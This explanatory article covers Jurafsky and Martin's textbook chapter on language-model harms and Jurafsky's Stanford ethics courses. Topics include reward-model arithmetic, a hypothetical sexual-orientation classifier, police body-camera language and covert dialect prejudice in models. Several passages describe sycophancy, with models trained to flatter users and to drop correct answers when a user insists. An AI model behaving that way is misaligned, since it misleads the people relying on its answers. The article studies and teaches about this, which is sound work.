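In preference alignment, the model learns from pairs of responses, one of which people (or another language model) preferred, so it also learns what not to write. In one of the book's examples, a parent going out to a movie asks the model to pretend to be the parent and chat with their daughter, who is home alone. In the preferred response, the model declines to be so dishonest and suggests a babysitter. In the rejected one, it agrees, asks for the daughter's name and says it will be fun to chat with her.

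To learn from such pairs, developers usually train a second program, a reward model, to give each response a score. Jurafsky and Martin show in the August 2025 draft how two scores become a probability. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where e is about 2.718. Suppose the refusal scores 2 and the offer to play along scores 0. The probability that someone prefers the refusal is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. Scores of 12 and 10 give the same result, because only the difference matters. With scores of 1.2 and 1.0 the probability is about 0.55, and with equal scores it is exactly 0.5.

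At the start of training, the reward model may have the scores the wrong way round, with 0 for the refusal and 2 for playing along. It then gives the human's choice a probability of only 0.12. The training program computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 2.13. It adjusts the reward model to reduce the penalty, which falls to 0.13 once the refusal scores 2 and playing along scores 0.

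The chatbot then generates responses to many prompts, and the training program adjusts it to produce responses with higher scores. Training on the score alone would make it lose much of what it had learned before, so developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly from the pairs.

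The formula works the same way regardless of why people prefer a response. If they like flattery, flattering responses get higher scores, and training makes the chatbot more flattering. Cheng and colleagues think optimising models for users' immediate satisfaction has probably already had this effect. So a method meant to reduce harm may be one cause of sycophancy. Jurafsky and Martin don't make this connection in their introductory chapter.

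Preferred answers need not be true either. When asked whether ketchup is a smoothie, one model gave a preferred response that all bottled processed foods in the United States are "smoothies". The rejected response was "Yes". Jurafsky and Martin say such pairs still seem to help as long as the preferred answer is better than the other, but they report no measurement of how much preference alignment reduces harm. In the August 2025 chapter, the sections on evaluating the method and on its limitations had headings but no text.

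### Remedies the book only names

Jurafsky and Martin describe two other remedies in about a sentence each. In constitutional AI, developers write down principles on safety and harm, then use them to generate training data and include them in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. An example earlier in the chapter, from the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude, includes a line about not encouraging self-destructive behaviour. In red teaming, a security team attacks its own company's system to find weaknesses before others do. Jurafsky and Martin cite the original paper on constitutional AI but no source for red teaming, and they give no results for either.

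None of these remedies would do much about lost jobs or concentrated power. The chapter gives some practical advice about the environment separately from its list of remedies. Developers can measure a model's energy use when they evaluate it, and for many tasks they can instead use a smaller program that needs less computing power.

### Wrong answers and human words

Jurafsky and Martin treat factual errors separately, as limitations that are "not necessarily safety and harm-related". Models hallucinate, meaning they make false statements and invent people and facts. They are also overconfident, using words like "definitely" when they are wrong. And they are poorly calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 90%, about 90% of those answers are correct.

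The separation is awkward because a year earlier Jurafsky and Martin had listed dangerously wrong answers to medical questions among the harms of language models, and a confident tone makes such answers more dangerous. Sycophancy can make a model wrong even when its first answer is right. In one exercise, students ask a model a question and then insist that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. They have to identify the problem and design a way to measure it. A good design would measure right and wrong first answers separately, since a model should change a wrong answer. If it changes right answers just as often, its changes depend on the user's confidence rather than the facts.

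The chapter ends with a warning about anthropomorphism, the habit of describing animals or objects in human terms. People have long done this harmlessly, as when someone complains that a laptop "isn't talking to the printer". Jurafsky and Martin consider words such as "understand" and "intend" misleading when applied to language models, because these words suggest a kind of agency that the models don't have. They still use "learn" and "forget" as convenient shorthand.

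Another exercise asks students to find three such sentences in the chapter, rewrite them without human terms, and decide which versions are clearer. The sentence on existential risk would be a good candidate, since it describes models as pursuing "their own goals". It could instead say that training may produce systems whose actions lead to disasters nobody wanted. This is clumsier, but it makes clear that the danger doesn't depend on whether a model can intend anything. Jurafsky and Martin write that Claude Opus 5 suggested some of the exercises in this release, but they don't say which.

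## What does he teach about ethics at Stanford, and what does linguistics add?

Two of the Stanford courses Jurafsky lists in *Previous Courses* deal mainly with the ethics and social effects of language technology. CS 384, a seminar on social and ethical issues in NLP, ran in spring 2020 and again in spring 2023. CS 329R, "Race and Natural Language Processing", last ran in autumn 2024. Jurafsky is on sabbatical for 2026–27. The only course he has announced for after that is CS 124, a more general class, which he will teach "probably in Winter 2028".

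### Red weeks and blue weeks

CS 384 was for students who already knew how to build language systems, and it required two other Stanford NLP courses first. In the spring 2023 syllabus on the Stanford University website, Jurafsky and his two teaching assistants divide the term into red weeks, on how NLP can "do no harm", and blue weeks, on how it can "do good". Students read a few papers for each session, posted short responses the day before and took turns leading the discussion.

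Most of the course was about harm. In the first session, on where data comes from, Jurafsky lectured on a 2018 paper by Fiesler and Proferes about what Twitter users think of researchers studying their tweets. Later sessions covered stereotypes, political influence, intellectual property, privacy and libel, and regulation. One was titled "Should we build it?", a question Jurafsky and Martin now ask newcomers on the second page of their textbook.

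The blue sessions included research on policing and on counter speech, which means answering hateful posts instead of deleting them. For one week's homework, students could work through a science-fiction activity with someone they knew or spend at least an hour coding "something that brings you joy". Their final project could be a computational paper, a position paper or a work of literature.

### Should anyone build this classifier?

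In the first lecture of Stanford University's *CS 384* (2023), Jurafsky asked whether researchers should use a language model to detect people's sexual orientation from their social media posts. The case was hypothetical but inspired by real research papers. In his slides, he noted that sexual orientation is private and doesn't divide neatly into categories, and that people face discrimination because of it. A label could affect someone's job, family relationships or health care, and in many places it could lead to prosecution.

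Later in the lecture, Jurafsky introduced three principles from the Belmont Report, a 1979 American report on the ethics of research on people. He presented them as a general checklist, but they also help identify what is wrong with the classifier.

The first principle is respect for persons, which means treating people as able to decide for themselves. To train the classifier, researchers need posts by people whose sexual orientation they know. Someone who came out to friends online has not agreed to help a program infer strangers' orientation. The strangers have no say either, and some of them have chosen not to tell anyone.

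The second principle, beneficence, requires researchers to ask who could be harmed, including by errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users are gay and that the program is right about 90% of people in each group. It will label 45 of the gay users as gay, but also 95 of the 950 others, so about two thirds of the people it labels gay are not. Where the police prosecute gay people, those 95 face a false accusation and the 45 face exposure. Better engineering can't solve this problem, because a more accurate program would make fewer false accusations but expose more gay people.

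The third principle, justice, is about who benefits from research and who bears its burdens. Here the burdens fall mostly on gay people, while the most likely beneficiaries are advertisers, employers or governments that want the information. The classifier would also benefit the public by warning them that such detection is possible, but that doesn't settle whether the people in the training data consented. A working classifier also carries a risk of misuse that a warning alone doesn't.

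Jurafsky called this "an easier case". Many systems have good and bad uses, and his example was image generation. He showed a pleasant picture of a walk among oak trees near Stanford, then a 2022 study of the same technology that he wrote with Bianchi, Kalluri and others. They tested Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from descriptions. When given prompts such as "a photo of the face of a terrorist", it produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. For "an attractive person", it produced pale faces, many with blue eyes.

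The program also exaggerated real differences between groups. In the United States, 56% of software developers identified as white, but 99% of the developers in the generated images appeared white. The first figure is based on how people describe themselves and the second on how faces look, but that difference could hardly explain so large a gap. The gap also contradicts the common defence that biased systems merely reflect society.

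Jurafsky ended the lecture's discussion of harm by asking who should decide what gets built. He listed developers, users, the people who created the data, universities, governments and society as a whole, and left the question for the students to answer.

### Race and natural language processing

Jurafsky taught CS 329R with the Stanford psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt. Students worked on practical problems, and the two teachers wanted computer scientists and social scientists to build things together. The autumn 2024 syllabus has weeks called "How We Police", "How We Judge", "How We Teach", "How We Work", "How We Connect" and "How We Advance". The readings range from the language of courtroom testimony to racial discrimination in hiring by language models.

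The final project counted for 60% of the grade. Students could analyse text from the instructors' partners in industry, schools and police departments, or from social media. They could also test a tool, such as software for moderating online discussions. Some data required ethics approval or a long contract, which didn't fit in a ten-week course, so students could instead write a proposal and try it out on sample data.

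### How police officers talk to drivers

One reading for the policing week, *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2017), came from the instructors' partnership with the police in Oakland, California. It covers 981 traffic stops from April 2014, of 682 Black and 299 white drivers. The 183 hours of footage contained 36,738 usable utterances by 245 officers.

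To measure respect, the researchers first showed 70 people a sample of 414 officer utterances in writing, each with whatever the driver had said just before, and asked how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial the officer was. The raters didn't know the driver's race, but on a four-point scale they rated the officers' words to Black drivers an average of 0.23 points less respectful.

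For the second step, the researchers used linguistic theories of politeness. According to these theories, people soften orders and other impositions so that the listener keeps some dignity and freedom of choice. They say "please" or "sorry", or they show concern for the other person. This matters in a traffic stop because the driver isn't free to leave. The researchers counted such features in each utterance and used the human ratings to work out how much each one raised or lowered respect. "Drive safe" and "no problem" raised the score, while "my man" lowered it. The program agreed with the average rater about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

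Finally, they used the program to score every utterance. White drivers were 57% more likely to hear one of the most respectful utterances (the top 10%), and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear one of the least respectful (the bottom 10%). The average difference in respect was more modest, at 0.05 on a standardised scale. For comparison, respect was 0.08 lower in stops where officers searched someone.

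The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the driver's age and gender, the officer's race, and whether the stop involved a search or ended in a warning, citation or arrest. Accounting for the severity of the offence made little difference. The gap also appeared across the 90 officers who had stopped both Black and white drivers, so a few rude officers did not explain it.

Voigt and colleagues acknowledge that drivers' own words may have contributed to the difference in respect, but officers were already less respectful to Black drivers in the first 5% of a stop, before most drivers could have said much. The evidence comes from one city and one month, and the program worked only from transcripts, so it missed tone of voice.

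The study is a blue-week project that also raises red-week questions. The raters gave written consent, but the cameras recorded drivers under police policy, whether or not the drivers wanted to contribute to research. The researchers kept the footage on a central server, passed police background checks and released only data without identifying details.

### People and what they mean

Jurafsky began the first CS 384 lecture with a 1992 remark by Herbert Clark and Michael Schober. They wrote that people wrongly think language is about words and what words mean, when "it has to do with people and what they mean". The police study shows why the difference matters. "My man" is friendly between friends but can sound disrespectful from an officer who has just pulled someone over.

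In section 1.5 of the August 2026 draft, Jurafsky and Martin apply this idea to chatbots. People in conversation build up common ground, the things they both understand and know they share. They do this by grounding, or signalling whether they have understood. In the book's example, A says "Can you hand me the box?" in a room with two boxes, and B asks "Which one?" because B knows the words but not which box A means.

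Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues, which found that language models tend to avoid asking clarification questions and so make wrong assumptions about what users want. With the two boxes, a wrong guess wastes a few seconds. But someone might type "How much ibuprofen can I give him?" A pharmacist would ask whether "him" means a husband, a toddler or a dog. A chatbot that assumes an adult could give an accurate answer to the wrong question, and a test of its medical knowledge wouldn't reveal the problem.

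Jurafsky and Martin write that analyzing conversations in a similar way can help researchers identify sycophancy and overconfidence. Jurafsky also wrote a 2026 paper with Cheng and Hawkins on why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. They base their explanation on pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people use context to work out what others mean.

### Judging people by their dialect

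Listeners also draw conclusions about speakers from the way they talk. Sociolinguists developed the matched guise technique around 1960 to measure this. Participants hear the same content in two languages or dialects and then judge the speakers' character. Since the content is the same, a difference in the judgments suggests an attitude towards people who speak that language or dialect.

Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and the linguist Sharese King adapted the technique for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The "be" follows a grammatical rule of African American English and marks something that happens habitually, so it is not a mistake for "am".

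The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. They never mentioned race. For each adjective x, they then calculated an association score:

q(x) = average of log [P(x after African American English) / P(x after standard English)]

Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.004 after the African American English version of a tweet and 0.002 after the standard English version. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. A positive score links the adjective with African American English, a negative score links it with standard English, and zero means the dialect makes no difference. The researchers also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because real job applicants don't write the same sentences, and the results were broadly similar.

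The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For GPT-2 and two other early models, the adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Americans had chosen the same three for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers named the race instead, the associations were much more positive. GPT-4 linked Black people with words such as "brilliant" and speakers of the dialect with words such as "lazy". The researchers call associations with the named race overt and those with the dialect covert.

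They conclude that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any researchers have recorded in people. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the people surveyed chose adjectives for a named racial group, while the models responded to tweets. A fairer test would show people the same tweets.

The evidence that the models respond to this dialect in particular is stronger. Hofmann and colleagues also tested the models on Appalachian English and on text with random errors, and found that a general bias against nonstandard writing couldn't explain the results. Individual features, including the habitual "be", were enough to produce the stereotypes.

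### Jobs and verdicts

The researchers then replaced the adjectives with occupations. The jobs with the weakest links to African American English included professor, psychologist and economist, which require a degree. Those with the strongest links included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Jobs that the models linked more strongly with the dialect tended to be less prestigious, though this association explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

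They also staged imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet, presented as the defendant's statement. The models had to choose between "convicted" and "acquitted", and the researchers counted whichever word was more probable, after adjusting for how likely each was without the tweet. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In a second experiment, all the defendants had committed first-degree murder, and the models had to choose between life and death. They chose death for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

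No court would hold such a trial, and the researchers oppose using language models for this purpose. A tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of guilt, so a fair system would have convicted both groups equally often. The results show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but not how much it would matter alongside real evidence, which might outweigh it.

### What human feedback left in place

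To find out whether training with human feedback reduces dialect prejudice, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They rated the models' top adjectives from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). For adjectives about African Americans as a named group, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For adjectives about speakers of the dialect, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance.

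The likely reason is that people who rate a model's responses will reject an openly racist one but rarely see the same request in two dialects, so they can't notice that the model treats the writers differently. Larger models processed African American English more accurately but had stronger covert stereotypes. A company that tests only for overt racism could therefore see its scores improve and wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

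One pair of models is weak evidence about a training method. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a better test by training Llama 3 and Mistral with several feedback methods. The covert associations again hardly changed, but the stereotypes differed from those found in 2024. Llama 3 linked African American English with both very negative and very positive traits, and when the researchers named the race, all the models' associations were negative on average. The contrast between polite overt answers and hostile covert ones may therefore not apply to every model.

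Some feedback methods may directly favour standard English. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American English. This may be fair, since many users might dislike a chatbot that imitated their dialect, but it becomes a problem if developers use the same scores to judge people's own writing.

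### Does the result hold up?

Later researchers have mostly found the same prejudice. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), researchers wrote 35 new pairs of texts and collected 144,402 responses from 19 models. The models answered questions about each text, such as whether a message was toxic or angry. The researchers compared the answers for the two dialects and concluded that, overall, the models reproduced racial stereotypes. The new texts are valuable because several other studies, including Barnhart's, use the same 2020 collection of tweets as Hofmann's group and would share any flaw in it.

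Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) reused those tweets in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* but changed the task. They had three models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, rate each tweet from 1 to 5 for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The differences in ratings were often small to moderate when the models saw one tweet at a time, but generally grew when they saw both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for hiring, where an employer may ask a model to rank applicants against one another.

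Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often increased the bias in these comparisons, which they present as contradicting the 2024 study. But Hofmann's group named a race, while Kondapally's told the model which dialect a tweet was in. A model could have learned to describe Black people favorably and still be biased against the dialect many of them write in.

The effects can also be small. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on judgments of tenants, neighbours and roommates. They found more negative associations for African American English and for Nigerian Pidgin, which was especially strongly linked with the word "foreign" when the person was a possible neighbour. But the dialect effects were only modestly larger than the change in scores when the only difference was whether someone liked red or blue.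 Some results made little sense as stereotypes, since Pidgin raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet" for a roommate.

A remedy may have to address dialect directly. Kondapally's group trained Llama 3.1 to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the results were inconsistent when it compared them side by side.
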